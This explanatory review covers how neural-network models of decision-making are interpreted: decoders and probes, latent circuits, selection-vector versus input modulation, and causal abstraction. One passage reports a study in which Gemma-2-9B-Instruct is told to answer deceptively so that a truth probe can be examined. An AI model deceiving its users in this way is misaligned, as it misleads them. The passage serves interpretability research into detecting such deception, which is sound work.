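The *eLife* assessment of Kim and colleagues called the findings valuable but the evidence incomplete, because of how the researchers trained the networks and analysed their dynamics. The reviewers wanted the researchers to make more use of the networks' equations, but did not ask for an account of what each neuron does.

One reviewer of Kim and colleagues argued that regression may not find the direction along which a network computes reversal probability. The reviewer proposed deriving that direction from how the network's update responds to small changes in its input and state, much as Mante and colleagues derived the selection vector. Kim and colleagues conceded that their method is not the only way to interpret the data and left other methods to future work.

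Kim and colleagues explain the mechanism only at the level of the axis. When they reduced the network's equations to a single equation for movement along it, the external input pushed the activity up and the recurrent connections held it back. Both forces grew by about the same factor after an unrewarded choice and shrank after a rewarded one. This describes how the networks move the estimate, but not which units are responsible, and the researchers had no equivalent measurement from cortex. Another reviewer asked how using only inhibitory units affects the results, and the researchers explained the choice but did not test its effect. The paper's discussion mentions types of inhibitory neuron and chemicals such as serotonin that other studies have linked to reversal learning, but the networks include none of them.

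### What the match supports

Besides switching at similar times, the networks and the cortex both have a direction of activity that shifts with each outcome, is stable early in the trial (given a fixation period) and keeps different estimates apart while the subject acts. This supports an algorithmic-level description such as "estimate how likely it is that the current choice has gone bad, update the estimate after each outcome, and switch when it is high enough".

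But the match doesn't show that the estimate is the ideal observer's. The probability that a reversal has happened should stay high after the subject switches successfully, whereas the recorded activity fell. After the switch, when the subject was mostly choosing the new option, activity in cortex still rose when a choice went unrewarded. For the ideal observer, an unrewarded choice of the new option makes it *less* likely that the reversal has happened, as on trial 5 of the example. A simple tally would show much the same pattern if it went up after each unrewarded choice, went down after each rewarded one, and fell back after a switch.

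Behaviour can help narrow down the possible algorithms. Marche and colleagues compared a task in which one option was usually good when the other was bad with one in which the two options changed independently. After two unrewarded choices in a row, monkeys switched 73% of the time in the first task and 53% in the second. This suggests that they used the link between the options and did not just learn each option's value separately. But the difference could also arise if the monkeys only counted unrewarded choices and needed fewer of them to switch in the first task.

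Another reason for doubt is that the networks learned by copying target choices, whereas the monkeys learned from rewards. *Emergence of hybrid computational dynamics through reinforcement learning* (2025) compares these two kinds of training on context-dependent decisions. Both produced accurate networks, but those trained by reward relied much more on oscillating activity, especially when the evidence was ambiguous. Copying an ideal observer may also leave out useful information about animals' errors. In *Setting up for failure*, Radmard, Bays and Lengyel (2025) fitted networks to the full distribution of behavioural responses, including errors, and the resulting dynamics predicted qualitative features of recordings from macaques. Networks fitted to only a few features of behaviour, or trained to do the task optimally, did not predict those features. Kim and colleagues' target, a single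 abrupt switch at about the right trial, is closer to these less successful approaches, so many different networks could meet it without working as the monkeys' cortex does.

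## Does a variable that can be decoded drive behaviour?

Kim and colleagues could push activity along the reversal axis in their networks but not in the monkeys, where they had only a correlation. Many of neuroscientists' claims about the information in a brain area also rest on correlations, often from a *decoder*, a function that estimates a variable from population activity. Decoders work in the opposite direction from the regressions in targeted dimensionality reduction, which predict each unit's activity from the task variables.

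### Training and testing a decoder

A linear decoder computes

ŝ = w·h + b

where h is the population activity, w contains one weight per unit, and b is a constant. If the variable is continuous, such as the speed of a movement, researchers use regression to choose the w and b that bring ŝ as close as possible to the true value on a set of training trials. If it has two values, such as left and right, they choose w and b so that ŝ is positive for one and negative for the other. This draws a flat boundary through activity space.

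Good performance on the training trials is weak evidence, because with 700 neurons and 300 trials, some set of weights will usually fit any labels perfectly, including random ones. Researchers therefore test the decoder on trials they left out of training. They usually repeat this until each part of the data has served once as the test set, and average the results. If the average accuracy is better than chance, the activity contains information about the variable.

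Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) argue in *Decoding the Brain* that being able to decode a variable from neural activity doesn't show that the activity represents it. They call the inference from decoding to representation the "decoder's dictum" and reject it because researchers rarely know what information a decoder relies on. One of their examples is the primary visual cortex, where neurons that prefer the same orientation sit together in narrow columns. Brain scans are too coarse to resolve the columns, yet decoders can read the orientation of a striped pattern from the scans. The decoders may rely on slight biases in how the scanner samples the columns, or on responses to the edges of the pattern, and the brain may use neither.

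Glaser, Benjamin and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Learning for Neural Decoding*, give a simpler example. A powerful enough decoder could classify images from recordings of the retina, because the retina has information about everything in view. But nobody would conclude that the retina's purpose is to classify images.

In an artificial network, a variable can be decodable and still have no effect on behaviour. Suppose colour, c, should determine the choice and motion, m, is irrelevant, and each is +1 or −1. Unit 1 has the activity c + m, unit 2 has the activity c − m, and the output is their sum. Motion can be decoded from the difference between the units, 2m, but the output is 2c, so motion does not affect it.

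| Colour, motion | Activity of the two units | Half the difference (decoded motion) | Sum (output) |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1 | 2, 0 | +1 | 2 |
| +1, −1 | 0, 2 | −1 | 2 |
| −1, +1 | 0, −2 | +1 | −2 |
| −1, −1 | −2, 0 | −1 | −2 |

The decoder is right on every trial, but motion never affects the output. If we add 1 to unit 1 and subtract 1 from unit 2, the decoded motion rises by 1 and the output stays the same.

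Real systems have many directions in which activity can change without affecting the output. In *Constraints on neural redundancy*, a fixed table of weights converts ten numbers that summarise neural activity into the two components of a cursor's velocity, which leaves eight such dimensions.

### A small circuit inside a large network

Langdon and Engel developed the *latent circuit* model because methods based on correlation don't include the interactions between task variables that produce a choice. They ask whether a small recurrent circuit, with nodes that stand for task variables, could generate both the activity and the output of a large network. The model has three equations:

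y = Qx

dx/dt = −x + f(w·x + w_in·u)

z = w_out·x

Here y is the large network's population activity, x is the activity of the small circuit's nodes, u is the task input and z is the output. The function f leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The table Q has a row for each unit and a column for each node, and each entry is how much of that node's activity appears in that unit. The columns have length one and are at right angles to one another.

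Langdon and Engel fit Q and the three sets of circuit weights together by minimising

‖y − Qx‖ + ‖z − w_out·x‖

added up over all trials and moments. The first term penalises the circuit for failing to reproduce the network's activity, and the second for failing to reproduce its output.

They applied this to networks of 50 units, 40 excitatory and 10 inhibitory, trained on the task of judging either motion or colour. The latent circuit had eight nodes: two for context, two for motion (left and right), two for colour (red and green) and two for choice. On held-out trials, it explained 96% of the variance in the activity of the network they analysed in most detail. Eight dimensions are enough to capture almost all of this activity, since the first eight principal components explain 97.9% of its variance, but it is harder to generate the activity from the circuit's own dynamics, as the latent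 circuit does.

In the fitted circuit, the nodes for red and for rightward motion excite the node for a right choice, and the nodes for green and for leftward motion excite the node for a left choice. The motion-context node inhibits both colour nodes, and the colour-context node inhibits both motion nodes. The circuit therefore suppresses irrelevant evidence before it reaches the choice nodes, as do several older models that neuroscientists built by hand.

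### From the circuit to the network's weights

A good fit doesn't show that the large network works like the small circuit. But if y = Qx holds at every moment, the rates of change must match too. Langdon and Engel substitute the equations for the two systems and multiply by Qᵀ, which undoes Q because of the right angles between its columns. This gives

Qᵀf(W·Qx + W_in·u) = f(w·x + w_in·u)

where W and W_in are the large network's recurrent and input weights. When all the totals inside f are positive, f changes nothing, and matching the terms in x gives

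QᵀWQ = w

The connection from one node to another is a weighted sum of all 2,500 recurrent weights in the large network. Each weight counts in proportion to how strongly the first node appears in the sending unit and the second node in the receiving unit. The network can also have other structure, so W need not be low-rank.

In practice the relation is only approximate. The fit is never perfect, and matching the terms requires the equation to hold throughout a region of states and inputs, but a network doing this task reaches only a small part of that region.

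Langdon and Engel therefore checked the relation directly by computing QᵀWQ from the network's real weights and comparing it with the fitted w. The two correlated at 0.89. This is good evidence because Langdon and Engel had fitted the circuit to activity and output without using the weights.

They also changed the weights. Let qᵢ be the column of Q for node i. Adding δ·qᵢqⱼᵀ to W changes the connection from node j to node i by δ. This rank-one change may alter many weights in W by small amounts, but it changes only one connection in QᵀWQ because the columns of Q are orthogonal.

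In the small circuit, weakening the inhibition from the motion-context node to the colour nodes made choices depend on colour when only motion mattered. The corresponding rank-one change to the large network had a similar effect. Weakening the connection from the red node to the right-choice node made right choices rarer in the colour context in both systems.

The task alone does not determine these connections. Langdon and Engel shuffled the network's activity between trial conditions and fitted new circuits to the shuffled activity. The new circuits still performed the task, but their connections varied significantly more than those of the circuits fitted to the real activity.

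### Stimulating along two motion axes

Langdon and Engel compared the latent circuit with a linear decoder that they trained to predict the strength and direction of the motion from the same network's activity. The decoder explained 53% of the variance on test data. Motion was as visible in the colour context as in the motion context along the axis given by the decoder's weights. But the motion signal along the latent circuit's motion axis was much weaker in the colour context, where motion was irrelevant.

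Langdon and Engel then stimulated the network along each axis with the same strength. In the motion context, stimulation towards "right" along the latent circuit's axis shifted choices as if the rightward motion had been stronger. Stimulation along the decoder's axis barely changed choices. They think that fitting the decoder for accuracy makes its axis less relevant to behaviour. That makes sense, because a decoder trained to give the same output for the same motion in both contexts will mostly use directions along which the context makes little difference.

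The comparison shows that this decoder's axis is a poor guide to how the network chooses. But weak effects from stimulating along a decoder's weights don't show that the network doesn't use the decoded variable. Suppose unit 1's activity is m + n and unit 2's is n, where m is the motion signal and n is a fluctuation unrelated to the stimulus. The exact decoder for m is unit 1 minus unit 2. It gives unit 2 a weight of −1 even though unit 2 doesn't respond to motion, which is why *Encoding and Decoding Models in Cognitive Electrophysiology* warns against treating a decoder's weights as a measure of importance. If the output is the sum of the two units, motion affects it, but a push along the decoder's weights, (1, −1), doesn't.

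The weights (1, −1) are a *filter*, which extracts m by cancelling n. Motion changes activity along (1, 0), which is its *activation pattern*. Each column of Q is a pattern, so Langdon and Engel compared a pattern with a filter, which may account for some of the difference they found. The regression vectors of targeted dimensionality reduction are also patterns, at least before the method makes them orthogonal. The failure of the decoder's axis is therefore not direct evidence against the axes that Mante and colleagues found.

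### One mechanism in 200 networks

Langdon and Engel trained 200 networks from different random weights and fitted 100 latent circuits to each, keeping the ten that fitted best. Each network's ten circuits were nearly identical, and the connections of the best one had an average correlation of 0.98 with those of the other nine. The connections varied about four times as much across networks as within one.

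The circuits formed three clusters. Most were in one cluster, where the connections were balanced between left and right and between the two contexts. In the other two clusters, context inhibited some sensory nodes more strongly than others, and the more strongly inhibited nodes compensated by exciting themselves more. When Langdon and Engel fitted a circuit from one cluster to a network from another by adjusting only Q, the fit was significantly worse than with a circuit from the network's own cluster. But in all three clusters, the context nodes suppressed the irrelevant evidence.

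This is a clear case of networks that share an algorithm but carry it out differently. It does not show that the task requires suppression. All 200 networks were trained with the same settings, including a penalty on high firing rates, and suppressing irrelevant signals is one way to lower that penalty. Langdon and Engel also found suppression in networks with other activation functions and with fewer constraints on their inputs, but they acknowledge that the solution a network reaches may depend on many settings.

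### A second look at the monkeys

Langdon and Engel also fitted latent circuits to the recordings from monkeys A and F, in which Mante and colleagues had found irrelevant evidence almost as strong as relevant evidence. Along the latent circuits' motion and colour axes, irrelevant evidence was significantly weaker in both animals. The fitted circuits again had inhibitory connections from the context nodes to the irrelevant sensory nodes.

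To find out why their result differed from the earlier one, they fitted a version in which the nodes could not affect one another (w = 0). The axes from this version showed much less suppression, similar to those from the regression methods. The same recordings therefore contain both kinds of axis, and which kind a researcher finds depends on whether the model lets the variables interact.

The evidence is weaker in the monkeys than in the networks. The latent circuits' axes covered only 11% of the variance in monkey A's neural activity and 7% in monkey F's, though the circuits fitted that small part well (r² of 0.88 and 0.76). The version without interactions covered about 1% in each monkey.

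Langdon and Engel also could not stimulate the monkeys' neurons along either kind of axis, so they looked at the monkeys' mistakes instead. If suppression keeps irrelevant evidence from affecting the choice, it should be weaker on trials where the monkey chose wrongly. They tested this on trials where motion and colour pointed to opposite choices, because errors there are more likely to come from a failure to follow the context. Irrelevant evidence was less suppressed on error trials in both monkeys and both contexts.

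This result links the latent circuits' axes to behaviour, but only by correlation. On these errors, the monkey's choice agrees with the irrelevant evidence, so a choice signal that leaked onto the motion or colour axis could make that evidence look stronger. Langdon and Engel report that correlation with choice does not explain the suppression itself.

### Suppression and the selection vector

Suppression may be compatible with the account of Mante and colleagues, even though evidence that their trained network did not use stayed visible in its activity. Langdon and Engel analysed the dynamics of their own networks and found the selection-vector mechanism there too. They conclude that the selection vector is a local, linear description of what the inhibitory connections do.

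Their activation function explains how both descriptions can be true. A unit whose total input is well below zero outputs zero, and a small change in its input doesn't change that. If the motion-context node pushes the colour units well below zero, a small colour pulse has no effect on their output. In the linear approximation, the overlap σ·b between the colour input and the selection vector is then zero. Unlike the selection vector, the latent circuit shows which connections are responsible, so researchers can use it to predict the effect of weakening them.

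The two accounts still differ on prefrontal cortex. In Langdon and Engel's account, the almost unweakened signals that Mante and colleagues found there are real but do not drive the choice, and the context nodes suppress the signals that could drive it.

### Probes in language models

Researchers who study language models call their decoders *probes*. They first worried that a probe might score well because it had learned the task itself, with little help from the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested this by probing an early language model, ELMo, for parts of speech. For comparison, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could learn the tags only by memorising them word by word. They defined a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on parts of speech minus its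 accuracy on the random tags.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The more powerful probe was barely more accurate on the real task and much better at memorising, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Control tasks help researchers choose a probe, but a selective probe can still read information the model never uses. As *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) recounts, Elazar and colleagues addressed this in 2021 by removing the direction a probe had found and measuring how the model's performance changed. They found that a probe's score did not reliably predict how much the model needed the information.

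In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements, told it to answer deceptively, and studied a linear probe for truth. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites the model's activity as a sum of a few directions, or *features*, chosen from 16,384. They ranked the features by how closely they align with the probe's weights, and separately by how much a small change in each would affect the model's preference for "True" over "False". Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both rankings, though chance would give about two.

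Removing 16 features that ranked highly on both lists changed the model's answer on 13% of statements, and removing 54 changed it on 27%. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6% of answers, and removing random features changed 1%. However, removing the probe-only features shifted the probe's reading about five times as much as removing the shared ones.

Part of this gap is expected, because Tiwari and colleagues selected the shared features partly for their influence on the output. The gap was also smaller when they ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half (12% against 8.5%). Removing a feature that aligns with the probe also does little if the feature is rarely active. When they took activity into account when choosing 16 features for the probe, removing them changed almost 18% of the answers. So the probe did contain information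 about what the model uses, but its weights alone were a poor way to find it.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, studied the difference between filters and patterns in three language models. To *steer* a model is to add a direction to its activity in order to change its behaviour. They compared directions of the form

(Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

scaled to length one. For truthfulness, Δμ is the average activity for true answers minus the average for false ones, and Σ describes how activity varies among answers of the same kind. The matrix I leaves any vector unchanged. When λ is small, the formula gives a filter that cancels irrelevant variation. As λ grows, the direction approaches Δμ, which is the pattern.

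In the example with activities m + n and n, suppose n has variance 1. A small λ gives the direction (1, −1), λ = 1 gives (2, −1)/√5, and a very large λ gives (1, 0). If the output is the sum of the two activities, a push of length one along these directions changes it by 0, about 0.45 and 1 respectively.

The three language models behaved similarly. The best probe for truthfulness in each had λ close to the average variance in Σ (which is 1 in the example). When Sadeghi and Becker set the strength of each push to give equal side effects on unrelated text, this probe steered the models only 21–64% as strongly as Δμ did, though Δμ was a much worse probe. For sentiment, however, the best probe steered the models about as strongly as Δμ (99–111%), so how misleading a probe's direction is depends on the concept.

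## Can recordings show which mechanism a network uses?

The trained network of Mante and colleagues, the latent circuits of Langdon and Engel, and a well-trained monkey all integrate the relevant evidence and ignore the rest. This description doesn't explain how the irrelevant evidence loses its effect. The context might change either the input that reaches the decision network or what the network does with the same input. In *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, Pagan, Tang and colleagues (2024) found a way to divide the effect of context between these two possibilities and tried to measure part of the division in rats.

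### Splitting the effect of context

A pulse of evidence eventually moves a network along its line attractor by s·i, where s is the selection vector and i is the immediate change in activity that the pulse causes. In a network that does the task, s·i must be larger when the evidence is relevant.

Let s₁ and i₁ be the two vectors when the evidence is relevant, and s₂ and i₂ the same vectors when it is irrelevant. Write s̄ and ī for the averages over the two contexts, and Δs and Δi for the differences (relevant minus irrelevant). Then

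s₁·i₁ − s₂·i₂ = (s̄ + ½Δs)·(ī + ½Δi) − (s̄ − ½Δs)·(ī − ½Δi) = s̄·Δi + Δs·ī

because s̄·ī and ¼Δs·Δi appear in both products and cancel. The term s̄·Δi is *input modulation*, and Δs·ī is *selection vector modulation*.

Pagan and colleagues also split Δi into a part parallel to the line attractor, Δi∥, and a part at right angles to it, Δi⊥:

s₁·i₁ − s₂·i₂ = s̄·Δi∥ + s̄·Δi⊥ + Δs·ī

They call the first two terms *direct* and *indirect* input modulation. This version of the sum applies when the line points the same way in both contexts; if the line rotates, there is a fourth term. In their rats, the choice axes for the two contexts differed by only 1.6 degrees on average.

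### Three networks that make the same choice

A network with two directions of activity is enough to show the difference. Let x be the position along the line, which determines the choice, and let y be a direction in which activity decays. Without input,

dx/dt = a·y

dy/dt = −y

The quantity x + a·y then stays constant, so the selection vector is (1, a). The table shows three networks' responses to one pulse of evidence, with the value for the relevant context first in each cell.

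| Network | a | Pulse adds to (x, y) | x just after the pulse | x after settling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0; 0 | (2, 1); (0, 1) | 2; 0 | 2; 0 |
| Indirect | 1; 1 | (1, 1); (1, −1) | 1; 1 | 2; 0 |
| Selection | 1; −1 | (1, 1); (1, 1) | 1; 1 | 2; 0 |

In each of the three networks, context acts only through the term the network is named after. In all three, x settles at twice the sum of the relevant evidence, so they make the same choice. Irrelevant pulses also remain visible in y in all three, so seeing irrelevant evidence in a recording doesn't rule out any of them.

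The networks differ in timing. The gap in x between the contexts is 2 from the start in the direct network, but in the other two it is 2 − 2e⁻ᵗ, which starts at zero and grows as y decays. A change in the selection vector s always acts with a delay like this. Since s·ρ = 1 in both contexts, where ρ is the direction of the line, the change affects only the part of the input that lies off the line, and that part takes time to reach the line.

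The indirect and selection networks have the same x at every moment, but pushing y up by 1 without any pulse would distinguish them. In the indirect network, x would eventually rise by 1 in both contexts, while in the selection network it would rise by 1 in the relevant context and fall by 1 in the other. Recording y would also work here, because only the indirect network's response in y changes sign between contexts. But in a recording of hundreds of neurons, the input may change with context in many directions that don't affect the choice, and telling which changes matter requires knowing s.

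### Pulses of sound

Pagan and colleagues trained rats to listen to 1.3 seconds of randomly timed clicks, about 40 per second. Each click came from the left or the right and had a low or a high pitch. In some blocks of trials, the rat had to turn towards the side with more clicks. In others, it had to turn right if most clicks were high and left if most were low. The researchers recorded 3,495 neurons from the frontal cortex of seven rats, mostly from a region the rats needed to perform the task accurately.

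Targeted dimensionality reduction gave similar results in these rats and in the monkeys studied by Mante and colleagues, with irrelevant evidence clearly visible in both. To test whether these results favour one mechanism, Pagan and colleagues trained 1,000 recurrent networks on the task. Most relied mainly on selection vector modulation. The researchers then replaced the input weights of trained networks with weights calculated to give any desired mixture of the three terms. All the resulting networks did the task, and their averaged activity resembled the animals'. Targeted dimensionality reduction therefore couldn't have distinguished the mechanisms, because it averages over trials with the same strength of evidence.

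Studying only the trained networks would have led to a different conclusion, because ordinary training again missed many of the possible solutions. The solution a network learns can also depend on its initial weights. *The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity* (2023) describes feedforward networks that learned one of two types of solution to a task of this kind, depending on those weights.

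Responses to individual clicks are more informative than averages. Because the researchers knew when each click came, they could use regression to estimate how the population responded to a single click over the following 0.65 seconds. They measured this response along the choice axis, subtracted the response in the irrelevant context from the response in the relevant one, and fitted a straight line to the difference. A flat line indicates direct input modulation, and a rising line indicates a larger share of the other two mechanisms. The slopes varied widely between rats. They also varied between location and pitch within the same rat, with no apparent correlation between the two.

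The theory also predicts how the mechanism affects behaviour. Suppose the animal's choice depends on the value of x when it commits to that choice. In the indirect and selection networks above, a pulse that arrives three time constants before then adds 1.95 to x if it is relevant and 0.05 if it isn't. A pulse that arrives only a tenth of a time constant before then adds 1.1 or 0.9, so relevant and irrelevant pulses still have nearly equal effects. The context should therefore matter less for late clicks than for early ones in rats that rely on these slower mechanisms, but equally for all clicks in rats that rely on direct input modulation.

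Pagan and colleagues found this relation, with a correlation of −0.73 between the slope from the neurons and the slope from the rats' choices. The correlation is negative because a late click leaves little time for a response to develop. They estimated the neural slopes from clicks in the first half of the stimulus and the behavioural slopes from clicks in the second half, so chance fluctuations in the same clicks can't explain the match. But the correlation is based on only 14 points, two from each rat.

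These measurements separate direct input modulation from the other two mechanisms. They can't separate a change in the input from a change in the selection vector, as Pagan and colleagues acknowledge. Recurrent activity too fast for the recordings to resolve could also look like direct input modulation.

### The same network can have either label

There is a further complication, which is that the division depends on how one describes a unit's state. The selection vector of Mante and colleagues came from an analysis of each unit's total input, before the tanh function converts it into a firing rate. Let δ be a small change in the total inputs, W the recurrent weights, b the input weights, and D a diagonal matrix of the slopes of tanh. Then

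dδ/dt = −δ + WDδ + b·u(t)

The firing rates change by r = Dδ. Multiplying the equation by D gives

dr/dt = −r + DWr + Db·u(t)

In the equation for total inputs, a pulse always acts along b, so only the selection vector can change with context. In the equation for firing rates, the pulse acts along Db, which can change because context alters the slopes in D. The pulse has the same effect on the choice in both equations, because if s is the selection vector for firing rates, then Ds is the selection vector for total inputs, and (Ds)·b = s·(Db).

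A rank-one network, with weights mᵢnⱼ/N, is the extreme case. When the network is described by its firing rates, its selection vector is n/N in both contexts, so context works entirely through input modulation. When the same network, with the same weights, is described by its total inputs, its selection vector is Dn/N, and context works entirely through selection vector modulation.

Pagan and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using firing rates, which are also closer to what an electrode measures. Their trained networks still relied mostly on selection vector modulation, so Mante and colleagues' conclusion about such networks held up. But input modulation in this sense can happen inside the decision network, as a result of the slopes of the network's own units. In this scheme, Pagan and colleagues classify Langdon and Engel's idealised suppression circuit as pure indirect input modulation.

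### Two models that fit the monkeys equally well

A more direct approach is to fit a model of each mechanism to the recordings and see which fits better. Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024), in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, did this with the recordings from monkeys A and F. Their models have the form

x(t) = A·x(t − 1) + B·u(t)

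y(t) = C·x(t) + d

Here y is the averaged activity of the recorded units (727 in monkey A), x is a shorter list of hidden variables, and u is the motion and colour input, which has to be estimated as part of the fit. In one kind of model, the recurrent dynamics A change with context while the input directions B stay fixed, and in another kind the reverse is true.

The task had 36 combinations of motion and colour strength. Soldado-Magraner and colleagues left out one combination at a time and tested how well each model predicted the data for it. The two kinds of model did about equally well. A model in which both A and B could change did no better, and a model in which neither could change did much worse. The fits explained only 27% of the variance in monkey A, but the data were unsmoothed and included neurons that rarely fired. A far more flexible model did little or no better, so the tie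 doesn't seem to be due to the data being unsuitable for linear models.

The researchers also tried both models on a trained network whose input weights they knew to be the same in both contexts. Again, both fitted equally well, but the model with changing inputs had warning signs, such as a very large number of hidden variables. Neither model had such signs when fitted to the monkey data.

The model with changing inputs can be right even if the inputs change only modestly, if the change affects the directions that the recurrent dynamics preserve. Mante and colleagues had considered a change in the inputs unlikely, but in monkey A the motion input was on average 38% weaker when it was irrelevant than when it was relevant, and the colour input was 22% weaker. The input directions also rotated somewhat between contexts. Some studies find that attention changes responses in sensory areas by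 similar amounts, while others report smaller or larger effects.

We can still learn something about the mechanism from the recordings, because the two models agree on several points. In monkey A, both need about 16 to 18 hidden variables. In both, evidence first acts along directions in which activity rotates and decays quickly, and later along directions in which it decays more slowly. Fits to the trained network did not show these two phases, so that network is an incomplete model of the monkey's cortex, whichever of the two models is right.

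The models predict different responses to a disturbance of the cortex. Soldado-Magraner and colleagues simulated a brief push along each of the first 20 principal components of the activity. In models whose dynamics change with context, the effects of pushes along several of these directions grow before they fade, whereas in models whose inputs change, the effects fade from the start. Models in which both change fall in between. An experimenter could look for this difference directly in the recorded activity. Briefly switching off the motion or colour signal in the stimulus would be easier, but in the simulations it produced only subtle differences.

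### Looking for a signature in the activity

Zhang, Feng and Min looked for a sign of selection vector modulation that wouldn't require disturbing the brain. In *Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling*, they describe a network as a set of paths from the input to the decision. Evidence can go straight to the decision, or it can pass through an intermediate variable. If E is the strength of each step, the total effect of the input is

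E(input→decision) + E(input→intermediate) · E(intermediate→decision)

Changes in the steps from the input count as input modulation, and a change in the step from the intermediate variable to the decision counts as selection vector modulation. A rank-one network has no intermediate variable, so if one analyses firing rates, as they did, it can't use selection vector modulation.

An intermediate variable should appear in the recordings as activity that rises after a pulse and then fades, without following either the input or the decision. Zhang and colleagues measured how much of the response to pulses came from such activity in 3,892 trained networks. This share had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the share of selection vector modulation.

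They also showed that such a measure can fail completely. They built two networks whose corresponding units have the same activity whenever the inputs are the same. Each network has a variable p that carries the evidence in both contexts and a variable q that carries it only in the context where it is relevant. In one network, the decision adds up q through a constant connection, which is input modulation. In the other, it adds up p through a connection that works only in the relevant context, which is selection vector modulation. The decision receives the same amounts in both, so no recording of undisturbed activity can distinguish the networks, however many neurons it includes. Knowing the connections would distinguish them, and so would pushing p in the relevant context, because that would move the decision only in the second network.

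A pair this perfectly matched is unlikely to occur naturally. A more practical worry is that the measure worked in trained networks because nearly all their activity served the task. When Zhang and colleagues added units that were active but did nothing useful, the measure became unreliable, and the brain probably contains a lot of activity unrelated to any one task.

### Should the description include the difference?

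One view is that the short description should leave out the mechanism. Rats with very different slopes did the task well, and a description that specified the mechanism would no longer apply to all of them. The distinction between mechanisms also depends on whether one analyses total inputs or firing rates, which suggests that part of the distinction reflects the choice of analysis more than anything the network computes.

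This view is convincing for the indirect and selection networks in the example, which make the same choice on every possible train of pulses. It is less convincing for the difference between fast and slow mechanisms. In the relevant context, the selection network's states (2, 0) and (1, 1) both stand for a total of 2, but x is 2 in one and 1 in the other. If the animal chooses before the activity settles, the total alone doesn't determine the choice, so the description fails the condition for validity. The description also mispredicts behaviour, because an irrelevant pulse just before the choice counts almost as much as a relevant one. In most of the rats, the effect of context on choices did shrink towards the end of the stimulus. How quickly the context takes effect therefore belongs in the algorithmic-level description, and it has to be measured in each animal because an average over the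 seven rats may not describe any of them.

The remaining difference, between changing the input and changing the selection vector, matters for predicting the effect of a disturbance and for finding where in the brain the context acts. Recording from upstream sensory areas would help but wouldn't settle the question alone. Suppose the selection vector is (1, 1) in both contexts, a relevant pulse adds (1, 1), and an irrelevant one adds (3, −3). The irrelevant input is three times as strong, yet it has no lasting effect on the choice. Pagan and colleagues therefore caution against concluding from a weaker irrelevant signal that the brain filtered it out early. Studies disagree about whether such early filtering occurs, and Pagan and colleagues suggest that it may vary between tasks and individuals.

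## Could any algorithm be read into any network?

Whether context changes the input or the selection vector depends partly on how one describes a unit's state. The broader worry is that, with enough freedom in matching activity to variables, a researcher might find almost any algorithm in almost any network.

Causal abstraction makes the worry precise by turning "this network implements that algorithm" into a testable claim. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) present it as a protection against "just-so" stories about a model's internals. A network's weights already give a complete causal account of it, so Geiger and colleagues ask when a simple algorithm is a faithful summary of that account.

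The test needs two translations. One, τ, turns the network's activities into values for the algorithm's variables. The other, ω, turns an intervention on the network into an intervention on the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if

τ(network after intervention i) = algorithm after intervention ω(i)

for every input and every intervention in a chosen set. The condition for a reduced description has the same form, but it covers only states that the network reaches by itself, whereas causal abstraction also covers states that an experimenter creates.

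### Transplanting activity

The usual experiment is an *interchange intervention*. A researcher runs the network on a base input and a source input. They copy the activity that corresponds to one of the algorithm's variables from the source run into the base run, and let the base run finish. They then do the same with the algorithm and compare the two outputs. The *interchange-intervention accuracy* is the share of trials on which the outputs agree.

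The researcher needs an *alignment map* to know which activity to copy. The most common kind is an invertible function that converts a layer's activity into a new list of numbers and assigns some of them to each variable.

Suppose the algorithm is (a + b) + c, the base input is (1, 2, 3) and the source input is (4, 5, 6). The source run has a + b = 9, so transplanting this value into the base run should give 9 + 3 = 12. Now take a network with two hidden units,

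h₁ = a + b + c

h₂ = a + b − c

whose output is h₁. Neither unit holds a + b, but the map u = (h₁ + h₂)/2, v = (h₁ − h₂)/2 recovers a + b as u and c as v.

| Run | (h₁, h₂) | (u, v) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | (6, 0) | (3, 3) | 6 |
| Source | (15, 3) | (9, 6) | 15 |
| Base with u from source | (12, 6) | (9, 3) | 12 |

The network passes the test. Copying a single unit would have given 15 (for h₁) or 6 (for h₂), so the researcher would have missed the variable without the map.

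However, these two inputs can't show which numbers the network adds first. Each number in the source is 3 larger than in the base, so transplanting the sum of *any* two of them gives 12. With the source (4, 5, 9), transplanting a + b should still give 12, but the alternative algorithm a + (b + c) predicts 1 + 14 = 15, so the output can distinguish the two.

No alignment map can find the rival in this hidden layer. The inputs (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3) produce the same activity but have different values of b + c, so the layer has lost the information that the rival needs. Many networks lose much less information about their inputs.

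### Why an unrestricted map can always succeed

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the alignment map may be any invertible function, every algorithm that solves a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it. The theorem covers transplants of activity that arises from real inputs, and it makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as finite texts and digital images are.
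- Different inputs always produce different activity in every layer.
- In every layer, some pattern of activity leads to each possible output.
- The network is wide and deep enough to give each variable its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, satisfy the second assumption with probability 1 before training, if rounding is ignored. They also checked 1,280,000 inputs to a small trained network and found that no two produced the same activity.

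The proof builds the map layer by layer. Because each input produces different activations in a layer, the map can convert those activations into a serial number that identifies the whole input. It can put a full serial number in the place assigned to each variable and another in a spare place. Any variable is then easy to read. For example, a + b can be found by looking up the input with that serial number and adding its first two numbers.

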